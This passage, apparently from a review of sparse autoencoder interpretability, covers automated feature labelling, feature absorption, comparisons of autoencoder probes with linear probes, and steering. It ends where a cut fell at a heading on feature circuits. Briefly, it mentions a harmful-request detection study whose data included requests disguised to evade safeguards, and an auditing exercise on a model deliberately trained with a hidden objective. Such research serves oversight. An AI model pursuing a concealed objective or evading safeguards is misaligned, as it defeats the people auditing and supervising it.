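*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced automated labelling and applied it to single neurons. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short label describing what they had in common. It then used only that label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly.

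Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for autoencoder features, which several later studies follow. It has five steps:

1. Record each feature's activity over 10 million tokens of text.
2. Pick 40 short passages on which the feature is active, and mark the active tokens.
3. Have a language model read the passages and write a description, which becomes the label.
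4. Give the label to a scoring model, along with other passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.
5. Compare its answers with the feature's real activity.

They estimate that labelling a million features costs about $200. The scoring model can judge whole passages ("detection") or whether the right tokens are marked within a passage ("fuzzing"). A label that identifies the right words but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Labels written from the strongest examples in the second step tend to be specific but may not fit the weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range can be too broad to mean much.

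### Three ways a label can fail

A feature may be active on texts that its label does not fit, or inactive on texts that it does fit. The label may also describe the feature's inputs correctly but not its effect on the output. Detection scores mostly test whether the label fits the inputs.

In an invented example, a feature has the label "requests for a refund", and a tester has a million passages to draw on.

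| | Asks for a refund | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Feature silent | 810 | 998,990 | 999,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tester picks 100 active and 100 silent passages at random. On average, 95 of the active ones ask for a refund, so a scoring model that follows the label gets 95 right and 5 wrong. Only about 1 in 1,200 of the silent passages asks for a refund, so the 100 silent ones usually include none, and the model gets them all right. The label scores 97.5 per cent, although the feature is silent on 810 of the 1,000 refund requests. To discover that, the tester would have to start from refund requests and check whether the feature is active on them.

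Either the label or the feature could be at fault. If the feature responds only to requests about plane tickets, a narrower label would be accurate. If nothing distinguishes the 190 requests from the other 810, no short label can be accurate.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an early test of the labels produced by Bills and colleagues, looked for all three failures. It treated each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every text about a concept and on no others. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. It also intervened on the neurons and found that they had little or no causal effect on the concepts in their labels.

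The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows how much the first failure depends on how one counts. When strongly active, the feature was specific to the bridge. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that strong activity makes up less than a tenth of the cases, judging by eye from Templeton and colleagues' graph, and that the feature is typically active on passages that have nothing to do with the bridge. The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". One reply was that weak activity affects the model's predictions less, so each case should be weighted by its strength. That seems right for working out what the feature mostly contributes, but it does not help someone who wants to use a "code error" feature as an alarm, because a low threshold would cause many false alarms and a high one would miss real errors.

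### Features that miss similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for the second failure without labels, so a bad label could not make a good feature look unreliable. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and had the model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

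They measured this for 2,061 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard label test, 82 (6 per cent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those on no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were good enough, the researchers took some that had failed to activate a feature, mixed them with real activating passages, and asked people to compare each with the feature's examples. The judges, who did not know which were which, rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, against 83 per cent of the real ones.

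The 6 per cent figure may be too low, because Tian and colleagues had dropped about four-fifths of the features they sampled. Some were active too rarely to test, and others stopped responding when the researchers shortened the passages. The researchers acknowledge that dropping these features may have favoured simpler ones.

The test is also easier to pass than one that starts from the label. If the refund feature responds only to requests about plane tickets, GPT-4.1-mini will write more requests about plane tickets, and the feature will look sensitive. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the prompt in early trials, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the labels being too general.

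Average feature sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew in all seven designs compared. Enlarging the autoencoder is the usual way to reduce its reconstruction error, but it also seems to make individual features less reliable.

### Why a feature for S can miss "short"

One well-understood cause of missed cases is that a more specific feature is active in place of the general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that was active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A second feature, for the word "short", was active on that word instead. The "short" feature's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

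Ablating this feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature active on the word. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over the role of the general one.

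The sparsity penalty encourages a general feature to stay inactive on some words that fit its label. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. Two separate features, each with value 1, rebuild the activation exactly at a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A single feature of length 1 pointing halfway between them does the same with a value of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower when this single feature replaces both and the "starts with S" feature is inactive.

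Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. An autoencoder recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed version when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Autoencoders with few active features per token tended to miss words, while those with many tended to respond to the wrong ones.

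Later designs have reduced absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries, in which a small first group of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so a general feature is less likely to stay inactive where a more specific one fires. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought this design had made substantial progress on the problem. Designers still test for absorption, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which describes an autoencoder built to learn hierarchies of features, measures it with the same first-letter task.

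### Labels for what a feature does

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature without describing what the feature does. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label got a detection score of only 0.6.

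In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary labels with two kinds of label based on outputs. For the first kind, they put the feature's direction directly through the model's final step, which turns an activation into a score for each token. For the second, they turned the feature up on 32 random prompts and recorded which tokens' scores changed most. In both cases, a language model wrote the label from the resulting list of tokens.

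The researchers tested the labels on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers turned up the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being correct.

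The ordinary labels generally did better on the input test, and the output-based labels generally did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the sources worked best overall.

The researchers then compared the two descriptions of 100 autoencoder features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41 per cent of cases. In 23 per cent the output-based description was more general, and in another 23 per cent the two covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For instance, one feature is active on text about business and competition, and promotes the idea of war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. In the remaining 13 per cent the descriptions had no clear relation.

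Neither test is demanding. The refund feature would pass the input test if at least one of the five sentences activated it, which would happen about 65 per cent of the time with a sensitivity of 19 per cent. The output test relies on steering, so a pass does not show that the feature has the same effect in normal operation. Still, the results show that a good description of a feature's inputs is a poor substitute for testing its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that Paulo and colleagues found a negative correlation between several input-based scores and one based on interventions.

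### Shared labels and duplicate features

A label may be true of a feature and also of many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. Detection scores can't reveal this, because the scoring model only has to separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't, and the label "plural nouns" may let it do that well for all 101.

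The 82.1 per cent probably overstates the problem for a single dictionary. The features come from many layers of both models, and a property that several layers represent could reasonably have the same label in each. Many of the labels also concern singular and plural forms, so the sample is not typical of a whole dictionary. But ten features labelled "she" came from one place in one model. If a paper reports only that the model used its "she" feature, readers cannot tell which of the ten it was.

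McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes the passages that activate a feature from those that activate its closest neighbours. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses a similar test, which includes passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Two language models write the labels, and each scores the other's.

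Features with different labels can also do nearly the same thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes two features of an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were active on 316 and 57 tokens, with only 7 in common, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either direction to prompts where neither feature was active raised the score of the same word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61). Someone reading only the input labels would take these features for two separate parts of an explanation.

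### Weighting features by how often they are active

Studies usually report the average label score over all features, counting each feature once. Smith and colleagues argue that this is misleading because readers want the features active on a typical text to be interpretable, so a feature that is active on every tenth token matters more to them than one that is active on every millionth. They recommend also weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

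In their extreme case, most of an autoencoder's features each respond to one particular pair of adjacent words, and the rest rebuild almost all of the activation. Suppose the activations have 2,304 dimensions and the autoencoder has 131,072 features. The 128,768 word-pair features have perfect labels, which score 1. The other 2,304 are active on every token, and nobody can interpret them, so their labels score 0. The ordinary average is 128,768 / 131,072, or 0.98. But at most one word-pair feature is active on any token, along with all 2,304 uninterpretable ones, so the average weighted by how often each feature is active is at most 1 / 2,305, or 0.0004.

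Real autoencoders are much less extreme, but Smith and colleagues found the same tendency in the ones they examined in detail, where features that were active more often had lower label scores. Across designs, the ordinary average scores showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages mostly fell as the number of active features per token rose. The researchers then changed the training penalty to discourage very frequent features, which largely removed them and tended to improve the weighted scores. They caution that training may simply have split each one into several rarer features that are just as hard to interpret. Some frequent features may also represent something real that nobody yet understands.

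Zhang and Wang tested a related idea on more than 600 autoencoders, sampling over 28,000 features. They ranked features by "dominance", a feature's average share of the total activity on a token. They also changed the scoring task, because some earlier versions could leave a label untested. If a tester draws passages at random, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 may be inactive in all of them, and a scoring model that always answers "inactive" then gets a perfect score whatever the label. Asking only whether a feature is active also ignores how strongly it is active. In their version, the scoring model is given three passages, with low, medium and high activity, and has to rank all three correctly, which guessing would achieve one time in six.

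The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8 per cent on average, against 64.1 for the rest. This small difference appeared in 65 per cent of the autoencoders and five of the seven designs. Zhang and Wang interpret it as a sign that dominant features more often mix several meanings. Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, which are other features pointing in a similar direction. In the median autoencoder, they had 1.64 times the average number.

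Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only how active a feature is. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, activity was a poor guide to which features affected the answer. Weighting label scores by frequency has the same weakness. To explain a particular behaviour, it would make more sense to weight each label's score by the feature's measured effect on that behaviour.

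### Comparing scores with expert judgement

All these scores depend on language models judging descriptions that other language models wrote. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three researchers who had worked with autoencoders to sort all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B into those with faithful labels and several categories of failure. Each researcher spent about two hours with a tool that showed the passages where a feature was active, labels from three language models and three scores for each label.

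By this method, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained. In most of the failures, which made up 43 to 47 per cent of all features, the passages where the feature was active had no coherent pattern. Far fewer features had a real pattern that the label didn't describe.

These percentages are rough. Each expert put only about 100 features into a final category by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues checked the results against 233 features that one of them had categorised more slowly with the help of a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across all categories, the experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. The tool was designed to show the experts ambiguous features, which made the classifier's task harder.

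The same 233 features allow a more direct comparison between experts and label scores. A rule that used only scores and the tool's default cut-offs classed 58 per cent of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained, and identified 10 per cent of them correctly. Experts correctly identified 67 to 87 per cent, depending on the session. But they were stricter overall, and recognised fewer of the well-explained features (55 to 75 per cent, against 84 for the rule). Different cut-offs would change the rule's balance between these two kinds of error, and the reference judgements are one person's view. Even so, a good score was not enough to rule out a feature with no coherent meaning.

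One expert also found two features whose labels each looked accurate until the expert compared them, a problem that testing labels one at a time would miss. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", and the second was active only on "state". The sessions turned up only 18 to 57 features with this kind of arbitrary division, but the tool compared only pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. It would probably miss cases like Chanin and colleagues' "short" feature, which had a similarity of just 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction.

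### Labels as working names

Defenders of labels usually say that nobody should treat them as findings. A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, calls a feature description a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. A researcher with a million features needs some way to pick the twenty worth testing, and searching the labels is quick. If a label is wrong, the researcher loses only a few hours, provided they test it before drawing a conclusion.

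A low label score may also understate how intelligible a feature is. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that label scores depend on the quality of both the feature and its description, and that some concepts are hard to express in a sentence. They tested features without labels by trying to pick out, from five passages, the one that didn't activate the feature. On 56 features from a small model, they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84. This is good evidence that many of the features have a recognisable pattern. Like detection, though, the test starts from passages that activate the feature, so it cannot reveal the refund requests that a feature misses.

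Labelling methods have also improved since 2023. Bills and colleagues had already raised scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several labels for a feature, tests and refines them, and ranks the results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) includes a filter that rejects features whose active tokens have unrelated meanings, and its instructions warn against vague labels such as "things" or "important words".

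Better labellers should help most with features that have a pattern the current label misses. In Kim and colleagues' study, all three experts traced most failures to the autoencoder rather than to labels that missed a pattern. A more capable language model cannot write an accurate short label for a feature with no coherent pattern. A more careful label for the S feature would have to list its exceptions.

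The newest results therefore support using labels to find candidate features, but not treating a list of active labels as an account of what the model did. One could test the second use directly by having a person or a language model predict each feature's value from its label, replacing the real values with these predictions, and checking whether the model still works. Paulo and Belrose report that they tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

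## Comparisons with linear probes on practical tasks

Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their artificial activations, so they can't directly check whether an autoencoder's features are correct. In early 2025 several groups tested features indirectly, reasoning that if features correspond to concepts the model works with, they should help with some task that people care about for other reasons.

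Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argued that the task used to test autoencoders should be real and hard to fake. Smith and colleagues wanted a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, so that the result would not depend on anyone's opinion of a feature's label. Both groups chose probing. An ordinary linear probe puts a weight on each of the thousands of numbers in an activation, and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few autoencoder features can go wrong in fewer ways, provided the features are the right concepts. Both groups therefore expected autoencoders to help most when the training data were poor or the test examples came from a different source.

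### A trial on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and took one layer's activation at the last token. Their baselines were logistic regression, which is a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, all trained on the raw activation. To build the autoencoder probes, they passed the activation through a published autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those.

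They scored every classifier by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose it gives three positive examples scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negative ones scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The positive example has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for answering yes, and it ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

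Training many autoencoder probes and reporting only the best test score makes autoencoders look good by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose among several methods as a practitioner would, by picking the one that did best on validation examples held back from training and only then looking at its test score. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An extra option can lower the score because validation results are noisy. If an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the validation examples and 0.88 on the test, while a linear probe scores 0.90 on both, the practitioner picks the autoencoder probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that offering several autoencoder probes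 creates more chances for this mistake. But autoencoder probes also did worse in a direct comparison of the best probe of each kind.

This was not very surprising, because an ordinary probe already works well when it has enough data. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, by making one class as rare as 5 per cent, and by flipping up to half of the training labels. Autoencoder probes did not improve the average result at any level of difficulty. For the flipped labels, the researchers compared a single autoencoder probe with logistic regression, because corrupted validation labels would have been an unreliable basis for choosing a method.

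The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, although a few datasets favoured autoencoders. In a separate test of eight autoencoder designs, newer ones did slightly better than older ones, but the improvement was much smaller than the differences between datasets.

### A living-room feature that only reads English

The fourth kind of difficulty was a change in the test data. For eight tasks, the researchers trained probes on the usual examples and tested them on 300 altered ones. Two of the altered sets were existing, harder tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three were in another language, and three changed the way names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the autoencoder probe. The researchers did not repeat this test on Llama.

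One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. When the researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

The feature failed as a classifier, but it may still accurately describe something in the model, which could well represent the English phrase separately from its translations at that layer. If so, the label is wrong and should have mentioned English.

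Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the labels could help improve the probes. They took three of the tasks where autoencoder probes had performed badly, had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels sounded, and dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This improved the results on two of the tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost when the data changed. In the living-room task, the feature ranked last had a label about laboratory equipment, yet it scored slightly higher on the French examples than the living-room feature.

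### Can people learn more from features than from a probe?

A person can see what a probe built from labelled features relies on by reading the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found two cases where this seemed to help, then looked for simpler ways to get the same result.

The first comparison used a well-known dataset of sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One autoencoder feature was active on ungrammatical text, but also on some sentences the dataset lists as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". The researchers checked the labels by having three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote differed from the dataset's label for 25 per cent of them. But an ordinary logistic regression trained on the same dataset also picked out mislabelled sentences, so the autoencoder was not needed to discover the problem.

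The single feature still had one advantage, on sentences where the vote and the dataset disagreed. It matched the vote on these more often than a probe using 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A likely reason is that a probe with many weights learns some of the dataset's errors, while a single feature has almost no parameters to fit.

The second task was to tell human writing from text written by ChatGPT. A feature that scored 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones more often ended with a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about writing style. The problem could again be found with the linear probe, which responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

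Kantamneni and colleagues also re-examined an earlier Anthropic report that probes on autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. That study had used each feature's highest activity across the whole text rather than its activity at the last token alone. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on a random sample of their datasets, the feature probes beat baselines that saw only the last token 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines also saw the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from seeing more of the text.

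*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* cautions that this does not settle every disagreement between probing studies, because another study with favourable results for autoencoders also looked at ways of combining tokens and used different models, data and classifiers.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues studied in more depth the task of recognising when a user is asking a chat model for help with something harmful. Their training set of 4,046 examples included harmful requests disguised to get past the model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful. Another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples contained requests from other sources and disguises that the probes had not seen in training.

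A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B got an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out in-distribution examples and 0.999 on out-of-distribution ones. No single feature from the original autoencoder came close. Probes that combined about 20 features did nearly as well as the linear probe in-distribution, but clearly worse out-of-distribution. The team had expected a few well-chosen concepts to carry over to new data better than thousands of raw activation values. It suspected that the autoencoder had seen too little conversation and trained it further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

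The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. On familiar test examples, these were about 0.002 worse than probes on the real activations. On the out-of-distribution examples, they were 0.048 worse with the original autoencoder and 0.039 worse with the one trained on chat data. A fall of 0.048 from 0.999 means the probe ranks about one pair in 20 the wrong way round, instead of one in 1,000.

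This is the most informative of the team's comparisons, because both probes had the same labels and could use any direction. They differed only in whether they had access to the information the autoencoder discarded. Part of the information about harmful intent was in the reconstruction error, and this barely showed in the results on familiar test examples.

The experiment was unfair to autoencoders in one respect. While inspecting features that separated the two classes in an early version of the experiment, the researchers found one that responded to question marks. All the harmful requests in the data were phrased as instructions, so every question was harmless. The researchers corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from the correction of a problem found with the autoencoder. They think they could have found it by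 other means, but aren't sure they would have.

The team named these results among its reasons for giving autoencoder research lower priority. It also mentioned a study by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat autoencoder probes at detecting deception.

### Detection and steering compared

A probe only has to detect a concept, while the best-known demonstrations of autoencoders used features to change what a model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from the published labels of autoencoder features, and a language model wrote 144 labelled training examples for each. The detection test also included passages that used a related word in a different sense.

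For steering, a language model judged each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the total zero. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
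| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small matrices that are added to its weights. Templeton and colleagues had informally compared their features with directions computed as the difference between class averages.

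The published label was often a poor way to find a feature. Using the training examples to choose a feature instead raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 with the same autoencoder. Wu and colleagues accept that the weak results partly reflect the labels. But even features chosen with training examples did only about as well as a classifier that counts words and uses nothing from inside the model.

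The features chosen for detection steered slightly worse than the labelled ones, and the linear probe steered worse than either, although it was among the best detectors. A direction can separate two sets of texts very well without affecting the rest of the model.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) thought autoencoders should be retested with better labels. They used posts from 11 question-and-answer forums, where users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag its activity best predicted, dropped features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored close to the LoRA result from AxBench but below prompting.

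Jørgensen and Hansen's method starts from features that match some topic well, while AxBench starts from a concept and measures how well one can steer towards it. The new result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for any given purpose. They also did not rerun LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better on these topics than on the AxBench concepts, so LoRA might have done better too.

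More interestingly, they could leave out the check on each feature's effect and lose little. Features that merely predicted a topic usually made the model write about it. Guo and colleagues had found that association poorly predicted the effect of ablating a feature, but they studied particular answers to particular prompts. Association may be a better guide for broad topics, since a feature active on posts about baseball has a good chance of promoting words about baseball.

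In late 2025, Wang, Hu and colleagues asked in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* whether autoencoders with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each a label score for interpretability and an AxBench score for steering. The agreement between the two scores, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.298. This is the share of pairs of autoencoders that the two scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

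The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders (0.54) and disappeared among those with the most active features. Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much turning each one up changed the model's next-token probabilities. This roughly doubled the steering scores, for instance from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. The improvement was unrelated to interpretability (τ = −0.07).

They conclude that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes for the most effective features, but their measurement does not quite show this. They compared interpretability with the percentage gain from selecting features, not with the steering score afterwards. An autoencoder whose score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 gains 200 per cent, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 gains only 100 per cent but still steers better. The study does show that a good label score is a weak reason to expect good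 steering.

### Language control and unlearning

Further results from 2026 are mixed, and many depend on details of the comparison. The survey describes a benchmark for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A direction computed from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation on autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods were applied at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In another study, an intervention on the parts of Gemma-2-2B involved in judging sentiment raised its score by 37 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3 with another.

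Unlearning is the attempt to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject while keeping its other abilities. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this for hazardous biology by fixing the related features at chosen values. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, it worked less well than existing methods.

Unlearning tests whether a set of features is complete more directly than probing does, because features that cover only part of a model's knowledge of a subject will leave the rest in place. But an attempt can also fail because it damages unrelated abilities, which is a separate problem from incompleteness. Some later methods suppress features only on inputs that seem to require it, and others use features to decide how to change the model's weights. The survey argues that nobody can credit the dictionary for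 any improvement until these methods have been compared on the same knowledge, side effects and attempts to restore what the model lost.

### Where features have helped

Autoencoders have done best at tasks where nobody knew in advance what to look for, such as finding the question marks in Smith and colleagues' data. A linear probe would also have used the question marks and achieved an excellent score, so someone would have had to become suspicious and investigate, whereas the autoencoder's features came with descriptions that a person could skim. The features don't have to come from the model under study, because the fault here is in the data. One could use a small open model's features to inspect a dataset before training a probe on a larger model with it.

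Ablating features can also work better than the alternatives when labelled examples are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues report this for a task from Karvonen and others, who wanted to stop a model from using regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its programs. Smith and colleagues regard the case as somewhat niche, because such a simple concept is probably easy for an autoencoder to capture.

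The task is harder when the labels cannot separate the wanted concept from an unwanted one. Sam Marks gives an example from his own work, in which a classifier had learned to predict people's professions from short biographies. Profession and gender always went together in the training data, so more training on it could not make the classifier use one rather than the other. The researchers read the descriptions of the features the classifier relied on and removed the gender-related features.

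Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also did well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would work on subtler problems, but does not affect the argument for trying it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation would arise often, because the effort spent on interpretability could instead go into collecting better examples.

The result was similar for auditing, which Smith and colleagues count among the promising uses of autoencoders. In one exercise, teams had to discover a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Marks, who helped to run the exercise, reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. He thinks this mainly shows that the training data were easier to understand than he had expected, and that the exercise was therefore weaker evidence for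 interpretability in general.

None of these uses requires a complete or exact account of the model. The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned probe when you know what you want to detect, and using an autoencoder when a reusable set of features can help answer many questions or raise new ones.

### Does a worse classifier mean a worse explanation?

Features that lose to a linear probe may still be the concepts the model uses. The probe's training examples define "harmful" the way the people who chose them did, and training searches for the combination of numbers that best matches that definition, whereas an autoencoder is trained without it. If the model's concept of "harmful" is slightly different, or if it has no single such concept, an accurate list of its concepts would do worse than the probe.

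Marks objects more broadly that even a perfect decomposition might not give a sparse probe an advantage on new data. He thinks the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not really a question about autoencoders.

A sparse probe can perform poorly even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose a label depends on the sum of 100 independent features with equal weight and variance, and the dictionary contains all 100 exactly. A probe restricted to 20 of them can still capture only 20 per cent of the variance in that sum. A perfect dictionary also wouldn't stop a probe from relying on misleading clues. It would contain an excellent question-mark feature, and a sparse probe trained on the uncorrected data would probably use it.

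Smith and colleagues consider both of these possibilities. They also consider that the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which would count against it. They suspect a mixture, and say they have become less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have won. Kantamneni and colleagues also allow that the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

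The reply is that a true decomposition should still help with some practical tasks. A researcher who worked on the DeepMind study told Marks that he had changed his mind because of the combined evidence, not any single experiment. Attempts at probing, unlearning and steering had all disappointed, the known faults of autoencoders were accumulating, and most of the successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. He would have been content with features that performed nearly as well as the probe, but he took a large gap as a sign that the features had missed the right concepts. He argued that if autoencoders were as big an advance as people had hoped, good uses for them should not have been so hard to find.

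This is a reasonable argument against investing heavily in autoencoders, and the number of tasks makes it stronger than any one comparison. It is weaker as an argument about explanation, because usefulness depends so much on the task. The survey gives the example of features that identify a text's language. Removing that information improves a search engine meant to match texts across languages, while strengthening it helps make a model answer in French. A feature can therefore help with one task and harm the other while describing the model equally accurately in both.

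Success on a task would not have shown that the features explain anything. The best steering method in AxBench was prompting, which reveals nothing about how the model works. A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 shows only that the information is present, which settles just the first of the five questions. Marks therefore counts a probe used only as a classifier as an alternative to interpretability, not as a competing explanation.

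The comparison between reconstructions and real activations avoids most of these objections. It doesn't depend on how many features represent harmful intent, and it gives both probes the same labels. It shows that even all the features together omit some of what the activations contain about harmful intent.

The comparison with linear probes does not test an explanation of the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues labelled requests as harmful whether or not the model refused them, so their probes predicted a human judgement and not what the model did. A commenter on their post suggested using features to predict what the model will do next, such as whether it will refuse, given part of a prompt. A feature that captured how the model represents harm could do well on that test even where it did not match the human labels.

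## Circuits built from features

Experiments on single features can show that a feature affects an output, but not how one feature leads to another. Researchers have tried to find this out by treating features as the parts of a circuit and measuring the connections between them.

### Sparse feature circuits

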